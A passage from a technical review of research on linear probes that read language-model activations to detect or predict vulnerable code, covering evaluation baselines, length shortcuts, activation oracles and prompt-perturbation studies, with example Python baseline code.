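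For SQL injection, the probe was perfect, but the prompt produced almost no verdicts to compare it with. When prompted, the larger 32B model flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions and called 68% of the fixed ones secure, so prompting can evidently work for this weakness. On the five C weakness types, however, the 32B model called almost every function secure.

The probe's accuracy, which averaged 82%, also differed between languages. It got 37 of 40 right on the four types with mostly Python code and 37 of 50 on the C types. SVEN's C functions for these types average 112 to 199 lines, while its SQL injection functions average 18, so the flaw is a much smaller part of the C text. This gap between languages helps explain why Yu and colleagues' results differ from those of Melo and colleagues, who tested only C. Wiryadi also found that detection of C weaknesses was at chance in preliminary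 runs.

### Ten test functions per weakness

Every per-type accuracy that Yu and colleagues report for the probes is a multiple of 0.1, and the F1 scores beside them fit five vulnerable and five fixed functions. The smallest validation splits in SVEN contain ten programs, and Yu and colleagues kept the test sets the same size for all types. A 95% interval for a share p of n items is, with z = 1.96,

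(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For eight correct answers out of ten, this gives an interval of 49% to 94%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a single weakness type, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 72%. Pooling the nine types gives 90 functions. The 14B probe got 74 of them right, for an interval of 73% to 89%. The interval is 69% to 86% for the 7B probe and 59% to 78% for the 3B probe. All three intervals lie above the prompted scores, including the corrected 55%. The main result holds despite the small test sets, but they are too small to show which kind of probe is best.

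The prompted scores were computed on more functions than the probe scores. For path traversal, the percentages are consistent with 49 vulnerable and 49 fixed functions, the number left in SVEN's training split after removing the four worked examples. Yu and colleagues therefore probably scored the prompts and the probes on different sets of functions.

They also seem to have swapped the titles of two appendix tables. The averages in the table titled as probes with PCA are 69%, 79% and 82%, which are the main results for probes without it, and the other table has the reverse problem. Their comment that probes without PCA did better overall fits the numbers only if the titles are swapped back. The last column of the table above uses the corrected titles.

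A more practical limitation is that each probe classified only functions for its own weakness type. In real code, nobody knows in advance which of the nine weaknesses to look for. If a researcher ran all nine probes and each independently flagged 20% of safe functions by mistake, a safe function would have a 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%, chance of being flagged at least once.

### Four labelled examples against a hundred

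Yu and colleagues gave the prompt four labelled functions and trained each probe on 50 to 150. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from having more labelled examples rather than from reading activations.

For Cichoń and Dmitruk's six models, the labels must have helped the probe find a direction that the answer doesn't use. These models ranked pairs no better than chance in the logit readout, which needs no threshold, so a better threshold wouldn't have helped. Labels could help by moving the threshold for a model that calls nearly everything secure, as the 32B model did on C. Such a model might still be slightly more inclined to say "yes" to vulnerable code, and a few labelled functions would then be enough to correct its bias.

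It is harder to tell whether the model already represented vulnerability along that direction or whether training the probe combined more general features into it. The number of labeled examples a probe needs is a rough indication, since a feature that stands out in the activations takes few labels to find. *In-Context Probing* (2023) attributes part of the success of probes trained on prompted activations to their larger number of labels. On a set of tweet classification tasks, such a probe needed about 40 examples to match a large model given a few examples in its prompt.

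Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUC by about 0.05 over a balanced training set, but the gain nearly vanished with 50 or more positive examples. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples. Training on few positive and many negative examples could help with security, where safe functions are easy to find but confirmed flaws are not. However, unrelated safe functions would bring back the irrelevant differences that paired examples remove, and spam is a much simpler concept than a vulnerability.

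A fair comparison would give both methods the same labels, for example by setting the logit readout's threshold on the probe's training set and adding as many worked examples to the prompt as fit. It would also let the model reason, which the instruction to answer simply yes or no prevented. Wiryadi made part of this comparison by testing three kinds of prompt on 147 pairs whose weakness types were not in the probe's training set. The probe beat the logit readout for all five models, but when the models reasoned step by step first, its lead was statistically significant for only one.

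### Why a nonlinear probe added little

A linear probe can only draw a flat boundary. Yu and colleagues also tried a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw a curved one. It scored 3 points higher than the linear probe on the smallest model and 2 points lower on the other two. The test set had 90 functions, so these gaps are only two or three functions, too few to show which probe is better. Melo and colleagues had far more data and also found little difference, with a peak AUC of 0.635 to 0.644 for an MLP and 0.648 for a linear probe.

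Yu and colleagues suggest that the task is simple enough for a linear probe, but the shortage of data is at least as good an explanation. A linear probe can already fit 150 examples perfectly in thousands of dimensions, so extra flexibility adds ways to fit the training set without making the probe better on new functions. The model has also done much of its nonlinear computation by a middle layer, and later layers can more easily use a feature that lies along a single direction.

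Neither test rules out a nonlinear signal. After the token activations are averaged, even a flexible classifier may be unable to recover the evidence from a single line. Lbath and Amini's probe, which had 0.57 million parameters and thousands of training pairs, improved on plain averaging by learning which tokens to weight. Researchers can also compare linear and nonlinear probes directly. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a search over ten layers with two versions each of a logistic regression and an MLP, or 40 settings per model. A fifth of the data was held back for the final test.

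### Methods that need no labels

Linear artificial tomography is a method for finding a direction in the model's activations without labeled examples. In Tillman and Mossing's version, the researcher asks the model about the concept, stores the last token's activations for many examples, subtracts them in pairs, and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. They still needed labels to decide which end of that direction means "yes".

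If such a method succeeds, it is stronger evidence that the model itself represents the concept, because the classifier was not trained on labels for it. Failure is weaker evidence, since the largest differences between functions may have nothing to do with security. Melo and colleagues found that probes distinguishing one type of weakness from another had a median AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for probes distinguishing vulnerable from fixed code. An unlabelled search through a mixed set of functions would therefore probably find what the code is about long before it found whether the code is safe.

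Activation oracles also avoid task labels. An oracle is an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that lets a model answer questions in words about activations inserted into it. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave published oracles the activations of 50 tokens ending at the changed code and asked whether the code had a vulnerability. The oracles ranked 43% to 52% of pairs correctly, which is chance. They also barely responded when asked whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check, a question that needs no judgement about security. The oracles therefore probably failed because of their own limits rather than a lack of information in the activations, since supervised probes on the same models ranked more than 80% of the pairs correctly.

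## Check that the probe is not reading a shortcut

A probe can tell vulnerable functions from their fixes even if the model knows nothing about security. The repaired `read_document` is three lines longer than the vulnerable version and adds an `if` and a `raise`. Activations contain information about the words a model has read, so a probe trained on many such pairs can learn that longer functions, or functions with more checks, are usually the fixed ones. It can also learn to recognise a project's naming style, which predicts the label when most of that project's functions have the same one. A flexible enough probe can even learn the whole task from the labels, relying little on what the model has learned.

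A high probe score shows only that information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. It does not show that the model learned the information in training, so that the activations contain more about security than the surface of the text does. It also does not show that the model uses the information, meaning that changing it inside the model would change the output.

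### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest check is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels and score it against the true labels of functions it hasn't seen. With shuffled labels, the probes of Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked 42% to 50% of pairs correctly, down from about 81%. Scores can fall as low as 42% because fixes change the activations in similar ways, so an arbitrary direction tends to be right or wrong on many pairs at once.

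A score well above 50% with shuffled labels would point to a mistake in the procedure, such as test functions leaking into the training set. But the check can't detect a length shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and length. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a control of this kind. Its attention probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with 88% accuracy, while probes with random labels stayed at chance. The paper concludes that the probes read out information and do no extra computation. But random labels contain no pattern to compute, so a probe that worked out the answers by itself would fail on them too.

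In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure how well a probe can do by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, and trained probes to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. This works on the test set because words from the training set appear there again. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

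| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real tags. But the large network can also learn almost any arbitrary assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, did not reliably help, but a smaller hidden layer did.

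*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, questioning why memorising should count against a probe and arguing that simple probes increase the risk of misjudging what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes ran on a randomly initialised model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so either can cause a difference in selectivity between two models.

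For code, the most useful controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on another task, where probes predict success from activations at different points in a model's reasoning. A probe could score well by detecting how far along the reasoning is. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same point, so a control probe can learn only the average success rate at each point. The real probes' AUC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. A researcher with unpaired functions could similarly shuffle labels within each project, so that the control probe could learn only which projects have a higher share of vulnerable functions. Paired data don't need this control, since half the functions in every project are vulnerable.

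### A classifier that sees only word counts

Another baseline discards the model and trains a classifier on the words of the code. The usual version, called tf-idf, gives each token t in a function the weight

(1 + ln c) · ln(N / nₜ)

where c is how often the token occurs in the function, N is the number of functions and nₜ is how many of them contain the token. Rare tokens get large weights, and the order of the tokens makes no difference.

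On Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, a word-count baseline ranked 72.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 81% or 82% for the linear probes on the six models they studied most closely. So word counts alone account for about 23 of the probes' 31 points above chance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which probes for moral distinctions, requires a probe to beat a word-frequency classifier by at least 10 points, a margin the vulnerability probes would narrowly miss.

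Even with cruder features, a classifier can do almost as well as a fine-tuned language model. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, described each function by 23 counts, such as the number of loops, type casts and pointer dereferences. On PrimeVul, where under 3% of functions are vulnerable, a classifier using only these counts reached an F1 of 20.3%, compared with 20.7% for the best of five language models fine-tuned for the task and 4.4% for random guessing. A classifier using just one count reached more than 90% of the best language model's score.

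How well a shortcut works depends on the dataset. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, the word-count classifier reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, against 0.96 for the best published detector. On DiverseVul it reached 0.11, against 0.48. A baseline score on one dataset therefore doesn't show how the baseline would score on another.

Some word cues are relevant to security. For example, a function that opens a file under a user-supplied name without calling `realpath` is more likely to have a path traversal flaw, and a word-frequency classifier can learn that. If a probe does no better than such a classifier, its signal may still be relevant to security, but its accuracy is not evidence that the language model contributed anything.

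### An untrained network

The most direct baseline for testing the model's own contribution is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Random layers mix information about the input words without destroying it, so a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can often recover what it needs. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear part-of-speech probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. It reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer.

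*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains that random guessing is the wrong baseline because a probe can beat it using either structure the model computed or structure already in the input. Comparing against a randomised network separates the two. The paper trains probes on 100 random reinitialisations of a model and measures how much better probes do on the trained model.

The trained network's lead over the untrained one varies widely. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes predicted how drug-like a molecule is with a score of 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. Only the trained network produces useful molecules, so the probes did not detect what training had achieved. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a search for meaningful features in three language models scored 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights and 0.76 to 0.84 after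 training.

Cichoń and Dmitruk list the untrained network among the checks they did not run, and one of their results makes it especially important. They trained probes on 67 models, from small ones to some with more than 30 billion parameters. The probe on each model's best layer ranked between 75.8% and 83.4% of pairs correctly, even though the models gave very different verdicts. If the probes relied on knowledge of security, the more capable models should have produced clearly better probes. Lbath and Amini found a similarly small spread, 1.1 points across three models, and concluded that all three contain the signal, but a signal that comes straight from the text would produce the same pattern.

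All these baselines take little compute. The code below builds on the probe from the previous section and assumes that `functions` lists each vulnerable function directly before its fixed version.

```python
from sklearn.feature_extraction.text import TfidfVectorizer
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

labels = np.array(labels)                     # 1 = vulnerable, 0 = fixed

def ranking(s):
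    return np.mean(s[0::2] > s[1::2])

def score(classifier, features, y):
    return ranking(cross_val_predict(classifier, features, y, groups=projects,
                                     cv=GroupKFold(5), method="decision_function"))

# Length: the shorter function counts as vulnerable
print(ranking(np.array([-len(tokenizer(f).input_ids) for f in functions])))

# Word frequencies
words = make_pipeline(TfidfVectorizer(token_pattern=r"\w+|[^\w\s]", sublinear_tf=True),
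                      LogisticRegression(max_iter=1000))
print(score(words, functions, labels))

# Shuffled labels: swap the two labels of a pair at random
swap = np.repeat(np.random.default_rng(0).integers(0, 2, len(labels) // 2), 2)
print(score(probe, X, labels ^ swap))

# Untrained network with the same architecture
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(model.config).to(model.device)
X_random = np.stack([vector(f, layer=19) for f in functions])
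print(score(probe, X_random, labels))
```

### Length, and code that the fix adds

In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the fixed function is the longer one 87.5% of the time. A rule that calls the shorter function vulnerable therefore ranks 87.5% of pairs correctly and beats all 67 probes. (The paper's main text gives 91% for this rule, and its appendix gives 87.5%.) Averaging activations over all tokens doesn't remove the influence of length. For example, the opening tokens make up a smaller share of the average in a longer function.

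To separate length from content, Cichoń and Dmitruk scored the same probes on subsets of the pairs. The last row overlaps with the others.

| Pairs | Number | Probes, range over 67 models (%) | Word frequencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths differ by under 5% | 564 | 72–83 (median 78) | 64 |
| Lengths differ by 5–20% | 319 | 80–89 | 85 |
| Lengths differ by more | 117 | about 85 | about 85 |
| Vulnerable function is longer | 125 | 41–64 (median 55) | 45 |

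The 14-point lead on length-matched pairs is the study's best evidence that the activations contain something that word counts miss. Consistent with this, a pair's length ratio correlated more strongly with the word-frequency score (−0.59) than with the probe's score (−0.33). *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) points out that a correlation with length doesn't by itself show that a detector uses length instead of information about the flaw.

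Matching the lengths to within 5% doesn't fully remove the shortcut. The paper's abstract gives 50% for length on these pairs, but a rule that picks the shorter function as the vulnerable one must do much better. The vulnerable function is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 were among the 564 matched pairs, the fix would be longer in the other 439, and the rule would still be right for at least 78% of the matched pairs, the same as the median probe. Adding a three-line check to a 200-line function changes its length by less than 2%, so many of the matched pairs are probably small patches to long functions. A probe is unlikely to detect such a small difference in length from averaged activations, but it may well detect the extra check.

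The pairs in which the fix removed code support this interpretation. A probe that recognised vulnerabilities should also work when the fix deletes a dangerous call, but the median score on these pairs was 55%. With 125 pairs, the 95% interval for such a score is 46% to 63%, so there may be a weak signal but not a strong one.

If a probe ranks 81.5% of all pairs correctly and 55% of the pairs where the fix is shorter, it must rank about 85% of the others correctly. On a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of both kinds, it would score about 70%. By the same rough calculation, word frequencies would score about 61% and the length rule exactly 50%. These figures mix results from different models, but the probe's 9-point lead over word frequencies is probably a fairer summary than the original 81%.

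The probe could also have learned this shortcut from the labels. A classifier that treats added code as safe is right on seven in eight training pairs, so training puts little pressure on the probe to find a direction that also works for deletions, even if the model has one. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained the probes on all pairs and used the subsets only for testing. Training on a balanced set would show whether the model or the data causes the failure.

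In Melo and colleagues' C dataset, vulnerable functions are on average 20% longer than secure ones, the opposite of what one would expect from fixes that mostly add code. To control for length, they used regression to remove the part of the activations that length predicts, then trained their probes on the rest. The peak AUC for single functions barely changed, at 0.64 to 0.66 for all eight models compared with 0.648 before. But these corrected figures do not cover the study's best result, that the vulnerable function scored higher in 87% to 88% of pairs, and added code is the easiest shortcut when comparing functions within a pair.

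Melo and colleagues also warn that their direction may partly capture signs of code changes in general, not only patterns specific to vulnerabilities. One of their results fits that concern. The ranking was as good at layer 3 of a 28-layer model as at layer 23, and the direction hardly changed in between, yet working out whether a pointer can be null at a given line would probably take more than three layers. To settle the question, they would need pairs from edits unrelated to security, such as refactoring, but the C++ refactoring dataset they found has only 16 examples.

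A simpler test, which needs no new dataset, is to add a redundant check to each vulnerable function, such as a second null check on a pointer that the code has already checked, and score the function again. If the probe now rates the function as safer, it responds to checks in general.

Lbath and Amini argue that their probe captures "the vulnerability itself rather than surface features" shared by the vulnerable and patched versions of a function. On PrimeVul, the probe labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in only 2.3%, which shared features can't explain. But a patch can also add a surface feature, such as an `if`, and a probe that detected only that would also reverse few pairs.

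### New projects and new weakness types

If a probe has only learned patterns specific to its training data, it should fail on new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes that detected malicious requests with over 98% accuracy lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Vulnerability probes have done better so far. Lbath and Amini's probe lost only a few points on unseen projects, and Cichoń and Dmitruk kept projects separate throughout.

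Transfer between weakness types is a harder test. Yu and colleagues trained and tested each probe on a single type. Melo and colleagues computed a direction from one family of flaws and applied it to pairs from another. A direction from buffer overflows ranked 83.9% of information-disclosure pairs and 80.0% of resource-leak pairs correctly. Transfer to and from injection flaws was weaker, at 70% to 75%. This suggests that the direction is not specific to one kind of flaw, but fixes of every kind tend to add checks, so a direction that only detected added checks would transfer too.

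Wiryadi tested whether probes transfer to disclosed Python vulnerabilities, using five open models of 7 to 33 billion parameters. He trained one probe per model on SVEN functions covering four weakness types (path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection). On 152 functions from other projects with the same weakness types, the probes had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.85 and were right 72% to 77% of the time. The models' yes-or-no answers were right 49% to 52% of the time.

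For the main test, Wiryadi took 234 vulnerabilities from PatchEval, a benchmark of real security fixes, and left out any with one of the four training types. Developers had repaired 147 of them by changing a single function. On these pairs, he compared each probe's within-pair ranking with a logit readout from the same model under three prompts: a plain question, a question with worked examples and a request to reason first. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. A dagger marks prompts that the probe beat by a statistically significant margin.

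| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2 | 66.2 | 60.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Plain question | 43.8† | 49.0 | 33.6† | 48.6† | 50.3 |
| Worked examples | 44.5† | 56.5 | 35.4† | 45.6† | 49.3† |
| Reasoning first | 57.8 | 55.5 | 44.7† | 53.1 | 56.2 |

All five probes did better than chance, and each beat every prompt on the same model. Their lead over reasoning prompts was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. But the significance markers seem inconsistent with the percentages. The probe's 17-point lead over the plain question for Qwen 14B has no dagger, while its 14-point lead over worked examples for Llama has one. With about 140 pairs, a 17-point lead should be significant no matter how much the two methods' mistakes overlap, so the tests may have covered fewer pairs than the percentages do.

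DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is as interesting as any of the probe results, because it is too far below 50% to be chance. With the plain question, the model gave a higher probability of "yes" to the fixed function in about two thirds of pairs. A researcher who turned the score around would get 66.4%, more than the probe's 60.8%. So this model's probabilities did separate the two versions, but in the wrong direction. The probe learns the right direction from its labels, while the prompt gets no such help. (DeepSeek-Coder also failed to give a verdict in 16% of its replies to the plain question, and the percentage leaves those out.)

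The written verdicts did much worse than the probabilities. The models gave the same answer for both functions in 90% to 97% of pairs with the plain question, 86% to 93% with worked examples and 72% to 86% after reasoning. They answered "yes" for the vulnerable function and "no" for the fix in only 1% to 13% of pairs. Much of the probe's advantage over a written verdict therefore comes from having a continuous score, which the probabilities also provide.

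Performance depended partly on whether the probe had seen the weakness type in training. The table compares PatchEval vulnerabilities of the four training types with those of other types, this time including fixes that changed several functions.

| Model | Types seen in training (169) | New types (234) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% |
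| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% |

The probes for the two Qwen models lost about 10 points on new types, while the others lost at most 3. The Qwen probes had probably learned something specific to the four training types as well as a general signal, which was about the same strength in all five models.

Wiryadi reports no length, word-frequency, shuffled-label or untrained-network baseline. Length is a particular concern because all five probes used some form of maximum over the tokens, which tends to grow with a function's length. If the Python fixes add code as often as the C fixes do, a rule that picks the shorter function could outperform every probe in the table. The study is good evidence that probes can tell fixed from unfixed code across weakness types, but weaker evidence that the models recognise unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability.

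### Asking an oracle

Cichoń and Dmitruk's activation oracles, the adapted models that answer questions about inserted activations, aren't trained on security labels, so they can't pick up a length shortcut from the pairs. An oracle is a copy of the original model with added weights, so it can take in that model's activations directly, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes.

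The oracles' answers help explain why they ranked pairs no better than chance. With the function's text as input, four of the six original models favoured "yes" for 87% to 98% of the vulnerable functions. With the activations as input, the oracles for these four favoured "yes" for only 5% to 40%. For gemma-2-9b-it, the oracle's added weights alone cut the rate from 90% to 25% with ordinary text as input. Some of the failure therefore comes from training the oracle and is not evidence about the activations.

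On the simpler question about a bounds check or a null check, the oracles' probability of "yes" was only 0.004 to 0.051 higher for the fixed function than for the vulnerable one. Not every fix adds such a check, so the ideal difference is well below 1, but it should be larger than this. The comparison with the probe is also uneven, because the oracles received middle-layer activations for only 50 tokens, while the probe averaged over the whole function and Cichoń and Dmitruk reported its best layer. A probe on the same activations the oracles received would show whether they contained the signal.

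*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists made-up answers and vagueness among the known problems of current oracles. It also describes how even a successful oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer the question itself. A correct answer would then show that the activations preserve the code, but not that the original model had noticed the flaw. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced the method, an oracle caught two of three factual errors in a film description. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

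### What each result supports

| Result | Decodable | Model's own knowledge | Used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cichoń and Dmitruk, all pairs | Yes, where the fix adds code | Unclear, since a length rule does better | Not tested |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk, length-matched pairs | Yes, beyond word frequencies | Some support, but no untrained network | Not tested |
| Melo and colleagues | Yes, for ranking pairs | Unclear, may partly reflect editing in general | Not tested |
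| Lbath and Amini | Yes, weakly, for single functions | Some support from unseen projects | Not tested |
| Wiryadi | Yes, for new weakness types | Some support, but no control for length | Not tested |
| Activation oracles | Not shown | No evidence either way | Not tested |

The last column is empty because none of these experiments changed the activations. Cichoń and Dmitruk acknowledge this, and say their probe shows only that a signal is decodable and doesn't appear in the verdict. In their comparison across models, the probes worked almost equally well on models whose verdicts were very different, so the verdicts probably don't depend much on whatever the probes found. A model could still use that information when writing code, even if it answers badly when asked for a verdict.

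Weissberg and colleagues came closer to testing whether models use a feature, though the feature they tested was the shortcut itself. When they changed a code metric, the predictions of the best fine-tuned detectors tended to shift proportionally, so these detectors seem to use the surface features that a probe might also pick up. Testing whether a model uses the probe's direction requires the same kind of experiment inside the model, by moving the activations along that direction and checking whether the verdict or the code changes.

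## Predict insecure code before the model writes it

The probes described so far read a finished function. A probe can also read the activations at the last token of a request, before the model writes any code. The researcher then lets the model write the program, tests whether it is secure, and trains the probe to predict the result. This probe can't rely on the length of a fix, because there is no code yet, but it can still score well by recognising tasks for which the model nearly always writes insecure code.

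Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, measured how much the security of generated code depends on the task, using 12 models and 899 tasks with security tests. Among programs that worked, the type of weakness a task tests for alone predicted insecurity with an AUC of 0.77. The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a program was insecure, and the choice of model only 6%. A probe trained on many tasks at once could therefore score well without detecting anything about the model's intentions.

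Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) avoid this problem in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* by comparing versions of the same request that differ by a few characters.

### One changed character

They started from the prompts of CWEval, which tests each program for both function and security, and edited one token at a time. They made 18 random edits to each token, six of each kind: replacing one character with a random letter, replacing three characters, and swapping the whole token for one that the model represents similarly. A typical Python prompt has 100 to 118 tokens, which gives about 2,000 edited prompts per task. CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B then wrote code in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

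The models ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next token and so should write the same program every time. When Sternfeld and colleagues ran each original prompt three times, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases, so nearly every change in outcome comes from the edit.

In one Python task, the function must unpack a tar archive into a given folder. The archive supplies its own file names, so a file called `../../etc/passwd` can land outside the folder. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote code that checked every name and raised a "Path Traversal" error if one led outside. The prompt was then changed by replacing the comma after "otherwise" with a V, in a sentence about returning `False` when something fails. The new code checked that the archive and the folder existed, then unpacked everything without checking the names.

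The error message is good evidence of knowledge, because the model both named the danger and wrote a defence against it. The defence passed the benchmark's tests but is incomplete. It uses `os.path.commonprefix`, which compares paths character by character, so an archive meant for `/srv/docs` could still write into `/srv/docs-old`. The repaired `read_document` uses `commonpath`, which doesn't have this problem.

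Edits occasionally helped. In a task to build a web address from a user ID, damaging the words "user ID" made Qwen3-Coder add a check that the ID contained only letters and digits.

### How fragile the code is

On average, the edits did more harm than good, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Edits near the middle of the prompt did the most harm. For most tokens, only a few of the 18 edits changed the result.

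The effect is easy to exaggerate because the study's main chart counts a task as affected if at least 10 of 2,000 edits (about 0.5%) changed the outcome. Many Python tasks were affected by this measure, but few of the edits to each one changed the result. In Go, fewer tasks were affected, but a large share of the edits to them changed the result. Some edits still made a significant difference at temperature 0.8, with ten programs per prompt, so the effect is not limited to temperature zero.

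Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, made larger cuts. They removed one grammatical phrase at a time from 150 requests, had three open models write the code and scanned it with CodeQL. In Python, the share of vulnerable programs rose from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4, from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen 2.5 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene-V2. (The paper's text says that the cut prompts were safer in Python, but its own table shows the opposite.)

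They also report that cutting a phrase from a late sentence roughly doubles the risk in Python. This result is less convincing because only long requests have a sixth sentence, and they compare these requests with all the other cut requests instead of with the same requests uncut. Tasks with long descriptions may be riskier even without the cut, which would fit the large effect of the task in Rahman and colleagues' data.

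Vague requests probably affect code security more than typing errors do. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, the rate of access-control flaws across ten models rose from 13.6% with the best-formed prompts to 49.8% with the worst. The rate of flaws in protection mechanisms rose only from 31.9% to 38.0%.

### Why one prompt is a poor test of knowledge

Changing a comma to a V in a prompt gives the model no information about security. If the model writes the security check for one version and omits it for the other, it had the knowledge to write it both times. A benchmark that runs each prompt once would record a success or a failure depending on the typo.

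A researcher can estimate how many versions she needs. If a share s of harmless variants leads to secure code, then k independently chosen variants all fail with probability

(1 − s)ᵏ

With s = 5%, 20 variants would all fail 36% of the time, and 60 variants 5% of the time.

Drawing more programs from the same prompt may not produce a secure one. Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of insecure working programs, every other program the same model wrote for the same task at the same temperature was also insecure. This shows that models repeat their mistakes, but it doesn't rule out an occasional secure program. Each program was compared with at most two others, and a model that wrote insecure code 93% of the time would produce about the same figure with two, since 0.93² is about 0.86.

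### A probe at the end of the prompt

Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and task where at least 10% of the edits changed the result. Each probe uses the activations at the prompt's last token in one layer to predict whether the program will pass both the functional and the security tests. They held out a random 20% of the edited prompts for testing. They used cross-validation to select a logistic regression for CodeLlama (layer 48 of 80) and DeepSeek-Coder (layer 25 of 62), and a small neural network for Qwen3-Coder (layer 34 of 48), though the choice of layer made little difference.

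The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each model, and AUC varied more between flaws than between models. Sternfeld and colleagues divided the flaws into two groups. In the first, the program fails to check or clean input from outside. In the second, it uses an insecure setting, such as a weak algorithm or loose file permissions.

| Missing input checks | AUC | Insecure defaults | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
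| Resource exhaustion | 0.857 | Broken encryption (AES) | 0.761 |
| Shell command injection | 0.830 | Loose file permissions | 0.728 |
| Injection into SQL queries | 0.780 | Predictable salt for passwords | 0.698 |
| Request to an attacker's address, via an API address | 0.763 | Temporary file | 0.690 |
| Path traversal (tar archive) | 0.749 | Weak cryptography (RSA) | 0.684 |
| Request to an attacker's address, via a subdomain | 0.741 | Predictable starting value for encryption | 0.673 |
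| Input validation | 0.710 | Slow regular expression | 0.658 |
| Running input as code | 0.706 | Signature check | 0.588 |
| XPath injection | 0.640 | Weak cryptography (DSA) | 0.584 |
| **Mean** | **0.753** | **Mean** | **0.674** |

They think a model settles some decisions before it starts writing and leaves others until it reaches the relevant word. Adding an input check changes the shape of the whole function, so the model has to plan for it. Choosing a strong algorithm may change only one word in a call. The two exceptions fit this account. The AES task, whose fix takes several new statements, scores highest among the insecure defaults. XPath injection, whose fix changes only the query and its arguments, scores lowest among the missing checks.

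The evidence for the grouping is weaker than its p-value of 0.009 suggests. Sternfeld and colleagues assigned the flaws by hand, apparently after seeing which ones scored high, and this tends to exaggerate the difference between groups. They propose a better test, training probes on activations during writing. If the explanation is right, these probes should do better than the earlier ones on insecure defaults and about as well on missing checks.

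It is also unclear how much of the signal concerns security, because a program fails the combined label if it is insecure or if it doesn't work. Probes trained to predict only whether the program works gave a similar pattern, with means of 0.731 and 0.675. Training only on working programs would separate security from functionality.

The random split also leaves a shortcut. It puts about 14 of a token's 18 edits in the training set and the rest in the test set. For the few tokens where nearly every edit changes the outcome, a probe only has to recognise which word was edited. Keeping all of a token's edits on the same side of the split would remove this shortcut.

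Even if the results are taken at face value, the probes would be weak filters. If the scores of good and bad prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUC of 0.753 that catches half of the bad prompts also blocks about one in six good ones, and one with an AUC of 0.674 blocks about one in four. Each probe also works for only one task, and training it required about 2,000 programs from that task.

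### What the probe adds to a second prompt

A probe reads the model's activations on the exact request without changing the request or the program. Asking the model whether the code it is about to write will be secure would add the question to the prompt, and much smaller changes altered the program in this study. The question might also remind the model about security. Asking in a separate run would leave the original request unchanged, but the answer would then come from the activations on a different prompt.

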